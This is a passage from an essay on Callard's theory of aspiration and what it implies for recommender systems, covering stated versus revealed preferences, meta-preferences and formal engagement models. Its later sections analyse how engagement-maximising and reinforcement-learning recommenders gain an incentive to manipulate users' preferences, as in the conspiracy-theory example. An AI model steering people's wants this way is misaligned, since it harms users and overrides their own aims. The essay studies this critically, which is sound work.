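Wolfson asks why that hope can't be part of Jane's reason. She has it now, is aware of it, and could give it if asked why she is taking the class. This would supply the ordinary desire that was missing from the runner's case. But it isn't quite enough, because a bare hope of finding something unforeseen would support a class in anything. Callard makes this objection to Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of revelation. To explain why Jane chose music, her hope has to rest on something particular she has already noticed about it.

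### Models to copy

Jane may have noticed other people who already have the value. Katsafanas remarks that all of Callard's aspirants are conventional, in that each has clear models of what it would be to possess the value. As far as he can tell, Callard never considers someone who aspires to value a thing that no one else values. Callard's account of outside help would be somewhat harder to apply to such a person, since no expert could tell her whether she was getting closer.

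In *Where did aspiration go?*, a review of psychological work on wisdom and virtue, Kim and Ferrari find that psychologists discuss aspiration only when discussing exemplars, and they urge the field to study it more broadly. In *The Role of Positive and Negative Moral Comparisons in Aspirational Projects*, Crockett argues that comparing oneself with moral exemplars strengthens the desire to be like them and helps make the project of becoming like them rational. If so, Jane's admiration for people who love music is one of the reasons she has from the start.

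A learner can have people to imitate without having a teacher. Paul Pena imitated Tuvan singers and taught himself the rest. Wolfson argues that how much a learner depends on other people's judgement varies with the activity, whether or not she is an aspirant. A student learning to write ancient Greek will have a hard time without a tutor to mark her work, but one who only wants to translate it into her own language can be entirely self-taught. A social climber learning to talk about wine has to accept correction from people who know wine, even if he doesn't care for it.

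### From a partial grasp to no grasp

Callard's definition gives the aspirant a partial grasp of the value she is pursuing. Wolfson mainly objects that Callard drops this partial grasp whenever she has a philosophical problem to solve. On his reading, Jane already fully understands the near face of her reason and will understand the far face only at the end, with nothing in between. He says that in Callard's world an electric light flickers on and off where there ought to be a dawn. He cites her claims that the aspirant must act in ignorance of what she is doing and that this ignorance, unlike a merely ambitious person's, "runs all the way down". In the same paragraph she says that aspirants are moved to look further, and he wonders what could move them if they know nothing.

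Wolfson traces the trouble to an ambiguity. Callard says that facts about where an aspirant is headed can't be restated as facts about where she currently is. But Jane is already headed somewhere, and only her destination lies in the future. Her partial grasp belongs to the journey, and Wolfson thinks Callard replaces it with an empty placeholder for the grasp Jane will have when she arrives.

He therefore redescribes the student as someone who is already interested in music and takes some pleasure in it. Perhaps she saw people she admires absorbed in listening and thought they were getting something she was not. She may have found a piece baffling, off-putting and intriguing all at once, roughly as Wolfson did when he first heard modern free improvisation. Or she may have read a critic who seemed to have heard everything she heard and more. When asked why she is taking the class, she can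 say that music appeals to her though she is new to it, that she has been curious since hearing a certain piece, or that she likes music well enough but can tell there is more in it to like.

These are a learner's reasons, not the ones an accomplished listener would give, and Wolfson finds nothing inadequate about them. When her homework drags, the student thinks back to why she enrolled. She might also allow herself a treat, but she doesn't depend on it. If she can't revive the interest, she may decide that music is not for her, and Wolfson would still be willing to call her an aspirant.

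Wolfson also offers a less flattering version of the student, which stays closer to Callard's text. This student believes that music is valuable but doesn't enjoy it much. She feels guilty about that and takes the class to correct a defect in herself. She needs chocolate and daydreams because nothing in the music draws her on. Wolfson says the subject could be stamp collecting or snail racing for all she cares. Even she has an ordinary reason, because she is strongly dissatisfied with herself now. Wolfson admits that he has pursued things in this spirit, and that at least some of the time he realised partway through that he didn't care about any of it.

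Callard's book has the beginnings of an answer. She concedes that without some grip on the value, aspiration threatens to turn into flailing. Her example is Sidney Carton, the dissolute lawyer in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who can't concretely picture himself as a different man and so, she says, doesn't aspire. She can hardly think, then, that Jane has no grasp of music at all. But she also claims that Jane values music too weakly for an internalist such as Williams to explain her conduct. Wolfson complains that she asserts this weakness without defending it, and that is true of the passages he quotes.

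Callard's comparison of Satisfied Sue and Aspiring Anne doesn't settle the matter either. The two enjoy and appreciate music to the same degree, but Sue is content with that while Anne aspires to appreciate it more, so Anne has a reason to take the class and Sue has none. Wolfson suggests describing Anne only as dissatisfied instead of aspiring. Dissatisfaction is a present state of mind, so an internalist can derive a reason from it. Wolfson replies similarly to Callard's point about when a teacher may tell an aspirant to try harder or give up. By then, he says, the aspirant's desire will have grown with her skill and will no longer be weak.

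Wolfson also disputes Callard's account of what aspirants have in mind while they work. Suppose a medical student says that she wants to help sick people and that changing her own values is beside the point. Callard replies that the student knows too little about what doctors do, from preventive care to bedside manner, to aim at it directly, and that for now aiming at it can only mean learning what it is. Wolfson points out that she has probably put a plaster on a sibling or looked after a sick friend. He adds that she is equally ignorant of the value of practising medicine, so if ignorance stops her from aiming at the practice, it should also stop her from aiming to acquire the value. He finds the attention that Callard's aspirants pay to their own progress especially odd in friendship, which she counts as aspiration, since most people getting to know a new friend would expect to be attending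 to the friend.

### Parenthood, farming and music

Wolfson asks readers to consider how Callard's examples differ before looking for what they share. Music and parenthood differ in more than how easy they are to back out of. An accomplished listener may like pieces she once dismissed, but her state resembles a beginner's, with more of the same interest, whereas a parent's state does not resemble a babysitter's in that way.

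The difference raises a problem for the theory. Ordinary reasons seem least able to explain parenthood, but a parent transformed by the first sight of a newborn is hard to portray as working her way rationally into a value. Music, languages and wine do involve the gradual work that Callard describes, but in those cases Wolfson's student already has interests that seem to explain it. Callard's prospective parents also do some gradual work when they fantasize about having children and watch other people's, though the watching may be closer to ordinary curiosity than to a special kind of reason.

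One extreme case is a tired city dweller who dreams of starting a farm but knows nothing about farming. Wolfson doubts that he even wants to run a farm, whatever steps he is taking towards one. Here a partial grasp really has shrunk to almost nothing, and Wolfson is inclined to call the result fantasy. Falling in love is the opposite extreme. New lovers don't know how the relationship will change them, but it would be absurd to imagine them forcing themselves to pay attention to each other.

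### Responsibility for a change one could not foresee

Callard also uses aspiration to explain how people can deserve credit for their own characters. In her account, a person is praiseworthy for a feature of herself to the extent that aspiration helps explain why she has it, and blameworthy to the extent that she has culpably failed to aspire to something better. Hartman (2019), in a review also called *Aspiration*, accepts much of the book but raises three difficulties for this account.

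The most serious objection concerns foresight. On a common view, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he was responsible for drinking and could have foreseen where it might lead. Hartman finds it plausible that people are likewise responsible for changes in their character only if they foresaw them or reasonably could have. But Callard insists that aspirants don't know what they are working towards. If they can't foresee the result, it seems to follow that they are not responsible for it to any degree. Hartman notes that Callard has possible replies.

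One reply would borrow from Katsafanas. Jane can't foresee what she will come to love about string quartets, but she can foresee that she may come to care about them, since that is why she enrolled. If a rough idea of what one is doing is enough to act intentionally, a rough idea of the result may be enough to be responsible for it. But the more Callard stresses the aspirant's ignorance, the less she can rely on this reply.

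Hartman also thinks that Callard's account gives some people too much credit and others too little. If aspiration is enough for responsibility, aspirants earn a little credit even for its earliest stage, which Callard says is outside their control. Meanwhile, someone who becomes more virtuous by following a self-improvement plan based on values she already holds earns none, because that is self-cultivation rather than aspiration. Most people would say she is clearly responsible for who she has become. Callard might trace the credit back to the aspiration that gave her those values, but she would still get no credit for the plan or the discipline to stick to it.

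The account of praise also depends on what Callard counts as a value. She denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster, because a gangster has nothing of value to come to appreciate. Wolfson thinks that she needs only a description of what a person values and how it organises his life, and that a mafioso's code of silence fits such a description. An essay in The Point recounts a related criticism by the philosopher Kate Manne, who objected in 2023 that Callard ignores the harmful things that people also call aspiration. Wolfson reports Manne's observation that Callard's examples are all rather high-class. He suggests that this is because people moved by vanity tend to pursue what society already admires, an explanation that fits his second student.

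### Words, justification and feeling

Some of this dispute is about words. Callard says that Jane has one reason with two faces, Wolfson that she has one reason and lacks another, and Katsafanas that she has several. Katsafanas notes that philosophers have no uncontroversial way of counting desires, and reasons are no easier to count. All three could agree about everything Jane does, including her refusal to copy the notes, and still count her reasons differently. Whether she "knows" what she is after depends largely on how much one thinks knowing requires. Whether a gangster's apprenticeship is aspiration is also partly a matter of definition, although on Callard's theory praise and blame depend on the answer.

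Even if everyone used the words the same way, people would still disagree about justification. Suppose Jane works hard for a year and finds that music does nothing for her. If she acted on curiosity and a wish to learn, as Wolfson's first student does, she had a perfectly good reason throughout, regardless of the outcome. In Callard's theory, Jane's effort never receives its full justification, just as Callard's own years in classics never did.

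The rest concerns what Jane feels and can say at the beginning: whether any piece of music had held her attention before she enrolled, whether she enjoys some of the listening, and whether remembering why she came is enough to get her through a dull evening. Callard and Wolfson give different answers because they imagine different students. A teacher who asked a class these questions in the first week would probably find students of both kinds. A student like Wolfson's first could give a teacher or a recommender something to go on by naming the piece that started her off and saying what she liked about it, while one like his second could name only the subject.

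## What clicks, stated preferences and wishes about oneself can reveal

A teacher can ask her students in the first week of class what drew them to music. A streaming service has records of what Jane plays and skips, and it could also ask her what she wants and what she wishes she wanted. Each kind of evidence settles some questions about her but not others.

### A skipped quartet

Suppose three subscribers play the same string quartet and stop it after four minutes. One dislikes chamber music. Another loves it but has had a long day at work. The third is Jane, who couldn't follow the music after the opening tune disappeared and switched to a comedy. The service records the same four minutes for all three, and if it has no other information, it will offer all three fewer quartets.

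*Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, describes news readers in a similar position. A reader may care about the economy and the climate but have energy only for sport and entertainment after work. She may read about sport because her friends talk about it, or because she doubts she would follow an article on climate science. Brown takes an older version of the argument from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another packet, and an onlooker can't tell which.

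The setting affects behaviour too. Morewedge and colleagues imagine that people save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of present income. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people like saving, while one trained on the second would infer that they don't. Jane would probably have heard the quartet to the end if she had been in a concert hall, sitting next to the friend she had arranged to meet.

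A longer record would soon identify the tired subscriber, who finishes quartets at weekends. Jane is harder to distinguish from the subscriber who dislikes chamber music, because she dislikes much of what she hears, but she keeps trying. After a month she might have abandoned six quartets, listening a little longer each time, while the other subscriber has not played another one. Brad would also keep trying, at least until the exam. By the time the record shows that he has stopped, the term is over, and the service has missed the months in which it might have treated the two students differently.

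*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour can't work without some assumption about how people choose. Suppose a smoker keeps trying to quit and failing. We would conclude that he wants to smoke if we assume that people do what they want apart from random slips, but that he wants to stop if we assume that people give in to temptation. Jane's record likewise fits both a woman who likes comedies and chooses well and one who likes quartets and chooses badly. Neither description is right, since she does like comedies better at present and is trying to change that. More of the same data would not show which assumption to make.

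Morewedge and colleagues grant that behaviour can still identify preferences nobody knew about. If Jane gives a quartet two stars but has played its slow movement three times, the replays suggest an interest that she has not noticed or does not yet trust.

### What Jane can ask for

When Jane types "I want to get into chamber music", the service can tell her apart from a subscriber who dislikes it. Her statement also gives the service a reason to treat a skip as a sign of difficulty, which supplies part of the assumption missing from her record. She could make this explicit by asking the service to keep offering quartets even when she gives up on them. Lyngs and colleagues describe asking people about their preferences as a way to let users supply such assumptions themselves.

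Jane's request doesn't help the service choose between two quartets, though. If it asked her to choose, she might pick the shorter one, or the one with a tune she recognised from an advertisement. She could say afterwards that a piece had bored her, but not whether it was dull, too hard for her this month, or one she ought to go back to next week. Her ratings would give the service less information about the quartets than an experienced listener's would, because they would mostly reflect how far she has got as a listener.

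In the 1960s the computer scientist Warren Teitelman argued that a system should work out what its users intended and correct their errors, a philosophy known as "Do What I Mean". Lyngs and colleagues recount the complaint that in practice his systems did what Teitelman meant, not what the user meant. Anyone who turns "chamber music" into a list of ten pieces is open to the same complaint. A user who has mistyped a command can see that the correction is wrong, but Jane can't check the list she gets in this way because she has no list of her own to compare it with.

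Asking people about their preferences also has more ordinary problems. Lyngs and colleagues point out that people answer differently when a choice is presented as a loss than when it is presented as a gain. Their answers also change over time, so a designer has to decide whether the latest one counts for more than the average over a week or a year. Morewedge and colleagues add that people often know the outcome of an intuitive judgement (those nachos are better) but not how they reached it. They therefore recommend combining stated preferences with behavioural data, rather than replacing that data, and studying where the two differ.

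When most users' behaviour differs from their requests, the cause may be poor self-control or a badly worded question. Jane's behaviour should differ from her requests for months, because she is asking for quartets and doesn't yet enjoy them. The gap would close if she came to love quartets, but it would also close if she stopped asking for them. A service that treated a narrowing gap as success could therefore meet its goal by discouraging her.

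### Authenticity and the feed

Brown asks whether recommenders help or hinder people in being their authentic selves. He thinks a person can be more authentic than someone else in one respect and less so in another, and he discusses two such respects. One is volitional alignment, an idea he takes from Frankfurt. People have it when they act on desires they wholeheartedly endorse. His example of someone without it is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire.

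The other is self-understanding. The lawyer can't act on her deeper desire until she has worked out what it is, and looking inward may not be enough. Perhaps she begins to feel frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Brown accepts that she partly constructed her wish to paint by answering that question. He thinks we learn who we are largely from other people. For example, a mother might ask her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month.

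Brown argues that current recommender systems frustrate alignment by design, because clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of what users want to want. He cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set phone limits they could not easily override. Participants were not paid to use the limits, but 78 per cent set binding ones and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

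This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would like. It also counts against Brown's claim that second-order desires cannot be inferred from behavioural data, because setting a limit is behaviour. Jane does something similar when she arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out. A recommender could learn more from such a commitment than from any number of skips, though Brad might make the same commitment in the week before his exam.

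Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix began offering her more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle questions about our own minds, since it is up to each of us what we believe, desire and intend. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question, which House answered herself rather than deferring to the software.

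In his criticism of Callard, Wolfson argues that the interesting part of the story of aspiration comes early, when someone happens to encounter something that affects her although she had no prior wish for it. He suggests we should ask what it is to be open to new pleasures. Many of these encounters now come through recommenders. A quartet that appeared unrequested in Jane's recommendations two years ago could be the reason she enrolled.

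But people can misread what a recommendation implies about them. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and notices that her feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and she starts seeing less of her relatives. In fact, the posts appear mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities they rely on. Telling Farah that "users like you" enjoyed an item doesn't help unless she can find out whether "like you" refers to her habits or where she lives.

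He also wants to give users more control, through surveys, a choice of feeds or a recommender they can talk to. He admits that most people ignore the controls they already have, and that control may make discovery harder. If House had specified every playlist in advance, she would probably never have seen the one that made her think. Brown's remedy is for the software to mention the similarity and then ask. For example, it could tell a user that she often plays music popular with a certain group and offer her more of it.

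### Whether Jane has a self to be true to

Brown's lawyer resembles the banker who left Wall Street for clown school. Once the lawyer has understood herself, she needs courage more than education. Callard accepts this as a real form of autonomy, but she says it "presupposes the existence of a real or true self", which not everyone has. An aspirant can work on herself before she has a real self for her choices to express.

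*Can Aspirants Love Themselves?* (Payne, 2026) presents aspiration as a challenge to Frankfurt's account of self-love. Frankfurt thinks that loving oneself involves loving wholeheartedly whatever one loves. Aspirants are conflicted and so not wholehearted, which seems to imply that they don't love themselves. Payne finds this hard to reconcile with the ordinary sense that aspiration can be a form of self-love.

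Brown's measure of alignment has the same problem. Jane doesn't wholeheartedly endorse her wish to love music, and if Callard is right, she can't, because people can endorse only what they already value. But she may well wholeheartedly endorse her taste for comedies. A recommender scored by how wholeheartedly she endorsed the way she spent her evenings might then do best by sending her comedies.

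Brown could answer that self-understanding includes forming new desires, as the lawyer did when she talked to her colleague. But he also says it would be strange to make oneself better suited to pursuits one naturally seeks to avoid. Jane, who pinches herself to stay awake at concerts, does something close to this. If a service told her that people with her habits rarely come to enjoy chamber music, Brown might say the message added to her self-knowledge. Callard says that being told a kind of value is "not for you" is one of the things aspirants have to struggle against, and that the struggle is harder for those who have come to believe it. A feed without quartets could discourage Jane in the same way, even if no one intended it, and for a reason as irrelevant as Farah's address.

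Wolfson's less flattering version of the student, who takes the class out of guilt, is a better example for Brown. If a service asked whether she wished she liked music more, she would truthfully say yes, but the service would learn nothing about music from her answer.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that recommenders should learn users' wishes about their own preferences directly. They worry that software trained to predict people has an incentive to make them more predictable, and so may change what they want. Some researchers would remove the incentive to change people, or penalise changes that seem unnatural. Ashton and Franklin object that users welcome some changes, and that telling these from the rest requires finding out how users feel about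 their own preferences, as well as studying what causes the changes.

A meta-preference, in the simplest case, is liking or disliking one of one's own likes or dislikes. Ashton and Franklin name the four combinations:

| | She likes the thing | She dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **She is glad of this** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **She wishes it were otherwise** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

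The subscriber who is content to dislike chamber music belongs in the top right cell and Jane in the bottom right. Their skips look the same, so the record was not enough to tell them apart.

Ashton and Franklin separate these attitudes from wishes about one's future preferences, which they call conative preferences. Someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them more, because he feels he is missing out on mushroom dishes. They say it would be bad for a recommender to change someone against such a wish, or to block the wish and trap her in a taste she wants to leave. A service that stopped offering Jane quartets after six skips would be blocking her wish.

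People also care how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which a person begins herself by gathering knowledge or experience, with manipulation, which someone else carries out without her permission. If a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences, it could ask her before showing it, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it had inferred about her. If her profile wrongly listed a taste for 1970s musicals, she could correct it, and the software would then treat the evenings she spent watching them as an anomaly. Jane could also reject "dislikes chamber music" in this way.

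Callard's argument makes it hard to see how people could consent to particular changes in their preferences. Suppose the service predicted that a certain series of quartets would leave Jane bored by the symphonies she is just beginning to enjoy, and asked whether she minded. She would have to judge the outcome by her present taste, which is the thing she is trying to improve. Ashton and Franklin hold that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, and give the example of someone who wants a burger when passing a fast-food restaurant but still wants to be healthy. Like the man at the gym, that person can say what health is. Jane's wish to love chamber music may be just as steady, but what she means by it will change as she learns.

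Katsafanas's reply to Callard partly answers this problem. If a rudimentary account of what one is doing is enough for acting intentionally, it is probably enough for consenting to be changed. People often agree to take classes on that basis. Jane can also judge how she is willing to change even when she can't judge the result. She might agree to hear the same quartet five times but refuse to let the service quietly hide the comedies. How the change happens matters more for an aspirant like Jane than for the man who dislikes mushrooms. He might be happy to wake up one morning liking them, but Jane wants to understand music, and a feed that changed her taste while she wasn't paying attention would not give her that understanding.

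Ashton and Franklin concede that their proposal does not rule out manipulation. A recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her approval. They don't know how easy this would be. An aspirant might be particularly vulnerable to it, since she expects her idea of the goal to change and looks to others for help in understanding it.

### Three executives in search of a metric

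Lyngs and colleagues imagine a meeting at Gamaface, a company whose software advises three billion people on what to do next. The chief executive wants one number that measures whether users are getting what they really want, and three colleagues offer rival answers.

Randy, a libertarian, would keep measuring engagement but also have the software occasionally ask users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to be doing, given their options. He expects addicts to give low scores, which would correct for their heavy use. But this check would work against Jane, who might well answer 3 ten minutes into a symphony and 8 during the comedy.

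Harald, a user researcher, would minimise regret. He would have users look back over a timeline of what they did and rate how closely each activity matches what their ideal self would do. Jane would rate the symphony above the comedy, so Harald's metric serves her better than Randy's. The metric works well for problems of self-control, where the user already knows what she would rather have done. It works less well for aspirants because, as Nichola, the company's ethicist, points out, people may fail to regret a choice when they don't appreciate what they could have had. Before Jane had any interest in music, she would have felt no regret about an evening without it.

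Nichola proposes two ways to look beyond the individual user. The system could learn from similar users with more life experience, by predicting what they would engage with and not regret. Or each user could choose a guide, such as a philosopher or a religion, and the system would steer recommendations by that guide's account of a good life. Randy finds the whole approach patronising and asks who the company is to decide what people should want.

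Of the three, only Nichola draws on knowledge that Jane lacks, so her proposals are closest to Callard's account of mentors. Morewedge and colleagues similarly propose training algorithms on people who have already reached a desired state, such as safer drivers or happier users. What people who love quartets play now is probably a poor guide for a beginner like Jane. It would be more useful to know what they played at about her stage, including the pieces they abandoned and came back to. The service would also have to include people who started in the same place and gave up, or its data might make the early pieces seem more effective than they were.

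Such data would be scarce. Morewedge and colleagues note that recommenders need many observations to predict accurately and so favour popular items over niche ones. Records of people who set out to love string quartets and succeeded must be rarer than records of people who like comedies. Even if there were plenty, somebody would have to decide whose example Jane should follow, because other people presumably began with similar habits and ended up loving jazz. Her request for chamber music settles that. It also partly answers Randy, since she chose the direction herself. She hasn't chosen the route, but students don't usually choose that either.

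Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric contains assumptions about the good life and that few arguments decisively favour one of them. They still think some are clearly worse, with clicks and time spent among the worst, and they would let users choose between versions of the three. Aspirants don't trust their own judgement yet, which would give them a reason to pick Nichola's that most users lack.

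### Missing evidence and thin evidence

Neither Callard nor Wolfson applies their dispute to recommenders, but one can infer what it would mean for these systems. If Wolfson is right, Jane's partial grasp of music already motivates her. A present interest leaves traces, such as a movement she replays, a piece she can name, or a question about where the tune went. Wolfson imagines a supportive teacher who helps a student understand more, step by step. A service could try the same, starting with the piece that caught her attention and going a little further each time. On this view, the evidence about Jane is thin, but better questions and more patience would improve it.

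If Callard is right, Jane's clicks, requests and wishes are not enough to show which quartet would be the better recommendation for her. That depends on the standards of the listener she is trying to become, which she can so far apply only in part. Her ratings should become better evidence as her ear improves. But the service would need to know how far her ear had improved before deciding how much weight to give them, and it couldn't learn this from the ratings themselves.

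On either view, clicks alone can't show what Jane is aiming at, even in principle, because the same record fits several aims. Her stated goal is good evidence of the direction she wants to go in, but it gives little guidance on particular pieces if Wolfson is right, and can't give any, even in principle, if Callard is right. A wish about her own wants can justify the service in persisting when she skips pieces, and it can limit how the service may change her, but it can't rank two quartets on anyone's account. Even Wolfson would expect a search for a partial interest to find nothing in his second student, who is interested in correcting herself and not in music.

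Callard's argument applies only to evidence about Jane. Other people already love quartets, and some have taught beginners or remember being beginners. Their knowledge is available now, although the later Jane's is not. But it is weak evidence about Jane in particular, because most of them have never met her.

A service could in principle test this disagreement by recording what a large group of beginners replayed, asked for and said they wished for in their first month, then finding out a year later which pieces they had come to value. If Wolfson's picture fits most beginners, the early signals should predict the later judgements fairly well. If Callard's fits, the signals should predict little beyond who kept going, and the experience of earlier learners should predict much more.

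## Mathematical models of recommenders whose users change

To model a recommender mathematically, the modeller writes down how the user chooses and what the software maximises, then works out what the software would do to that user. The model can't show how Jane's taste in music will actually develop. In some models the user has conflicting wants that never change. In others, what the software shows her affects what she wants later.

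### Wants that conflict but stay fixed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it elsewhere. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it treats a longer session as a sign of a happier user.

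Each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the model counts the forward-looking self's preferences as her real ones. Items arrive one at a time. An item is worth v on average to her forward-looking self, and it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that her forward-looking self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. She may not stop, though, because with probability p an item appeals to her impulsive self and she goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. She can expect:

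Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wanted, and the second covers the part when she couldn't stop. If the utility would be negative, she stays away.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user consumes ten items on average and gets a utility of 5. The platform can raise the average to fourteen items in two ways, and it sees the same average session length in both cases. If it raises p to 0.8, her utility falls to 1. If it leaves p at zero and raises q to about 0.93, by finding content that interests her for longer, her utility rises to 7.

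Raising p further lengthens the session until p reaches five-sixths, when she consumes fifteen items and gets zero utility. Beyond that point she quits, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform varies only moreishness, the content that maximises engagement gives the user zero utility. In another version, more moreish items are also somewhat more valuable. The best content for the user may then be a little moreish, but the content that holds her longest still gives her zero utility.

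These are proofs about imagined users, so they can't show how many real sessions are of the bad kind. They do show that a platform can harm people while trying to please them, and part of Jane's Wednesday, when she gave up on a symphony for a comedy, may fit the model. On Tuesday she sat through a whole symphony that gave her little pleasure, in the hope that later ones would give her more. The model doesn't fit that, because v doesn't rise however many symphonies she hears. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this out deliberately, noting that models of addiction let past consumption change later utility and that theirs does not.

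Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item a user picks, rather than how long she stays. Each item has two values for her. Enrichment is what she really gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. She chooses the option with the highest choice score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives enrichment when she chooses. She can always choose an outside option instead, such as sleep, homework or another app. She gives enrichment more weight when she rates an item afterwards, because rating takes more thought.

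One of the three learned about outside options from a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, which went back to Netflix unwatched after four months. The same person finally watched the film on a fifteen-hour flight. Recommending the most enriching item doesn't help if the user won't choose it. Suppose Jane's λ is 0.25 and her options this evening are these, with invented values:

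| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string quartet | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A documentary about a quartet on tour | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| A comedy | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Scrolling on her phone (outside option) | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

If the service offers only the quartet, Jane scrolls on her phone and gets 1. If it offers only the comedy, she watches it and gets 4. The best single recommendation is the documentary, which she watches, getting 6. But if the service offers the documentary and the comedy together, she picks the comedy and gets 4 instead of 6. In most recommender models, an extra item can't make the user worse off, since the user can ignore it.

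Anwar and colleagues prove which rule is best when the platform knows everything except which outside option the user will have. In each round, the platform should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user turns it down. They tested this rule on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, even when the software had to estimate the values from past behaviour. It also did best in a simulation built on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens records no clicks, so the researchers simulated them, and they assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone. The simulated users in every test chose as the model assumes, so the results show that the rule works for people who choose that way, but not that real people do.

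### Why fixed enrichment does not describe an aspirant

This model gives the quartet a single enrichment value for Jane, which doesn't change when she hears it. The table above uses 8, but that is roughly what the quartet would be worth to her if she became a music lover. This month it may be worth 2. From her ratings and choices, the software would probably infer that quartets neither tempt nor enrich her, and it would have no reason to recommend another.

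The proof depends on the same assumption. It reorders the recommendations, which changes nothing else if an item is worth the same whenever the user gets to it. For Jane the order matters, because hearing a first quartet may make the second more rewarding. The model also removes each item once the user has consumed it, to prevent repetition, but a beginner may need to hear the same slow movement five times.

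Anwar and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that their recommender only uncovers desires that temptation has obscured. They expect that users choosing at the outset would always prefer it to a recommender that maximises engagement. This is plausible for someone who already loves quartets but keeps watching comedies instead. It is less plausible for Jane, because she would still find the quartet dull even if every temptation were removed.

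### A hundred sessions with Jane

Now suppose Jane's enjoyment depends on what she has already played. In each session, the service offers her one of three things and scores it by how much she likes it at the time. The numbers are invented.

| | First score | Gain per session | Highest score | Total over 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 6 | none | 6 | 600 |
| Quartets | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 707 |
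| A simple game | 5 | 0.2 | 9 | 858 |

A system that looks only one step ahead plays Jane pop forever, because pop's score of 6 is higher than the other two. Since she never hears a quartet or plays the game, those scores never rise, and she stays where she started.

A system that adds up scores over all hundred sessions can choose quartets despite their dull beginning. The quartets reach 8 in the thirty-first session, and their running total passes pop's in the forty-seventh. If pop and quartets were the only options, the system would play quartets, as Jane hoped. But the game is ahead of the quartets in every session and totals 858, so the system teaches her to love the game instead.

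The system recommends the game to Jane because she starts closer to liking it than to liking music, and ends up liking it more. She never asked for the game, and she had enrolled in a music class, but the scores don't include her enrollment. The system treats coming to like the game and coming to like music as the same kind of change.

### The incentive to change the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in general terms by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of a sequence of decisions. The standard model consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates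 things. The system's actions can change this state, and each state has its own rewards. The same quartet can therefore be worth 2 to Jane in one cognitive state and 8 in another, and the designer has to decide which state's rewards the system should maximise.

Their example is Bob, who would prefer never to see conspiracy theories. He gives the first one the system shows him a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100. If the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at the time of each exposure, its total becomes positive at the third. Its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is therefore always to influence him, even though Bob as he was at the start would have objected throughout.

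Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts software to increase its total reward over many steps, usually add up rewards in this way. The reward is engagement, which at each step depends on the user's state at that time. Because users' changing tastes are part of the software's environment, it can increase its total reward by moving them towards states that yield more engagement, even if nobody instructs it to change people.

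Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a user with two possible sets of preferences, when the outcome of each action is certain and the change from the first set to the second is irreversible. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than the best policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy will change the user, given a long enough horizon. Jane's scores move gradually, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover her, but the arithmetic is similar. Quartets eventually give 8 a session and the game 9, compared with 6 for pop, and a long horizon leaves time to make up for the early losses.

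Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon, which some researchers have recommended as a remedy, has mixed effects. A system that plans over fewer steps has fewer ways to influence people, but it can no longer learn to do things that take many steps, such as teaching a complicated idea. Jane's quartets are another example. A short horizon doesn't prevent all harmful influence, either. Clickbait attracts clicks at once and destroys the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

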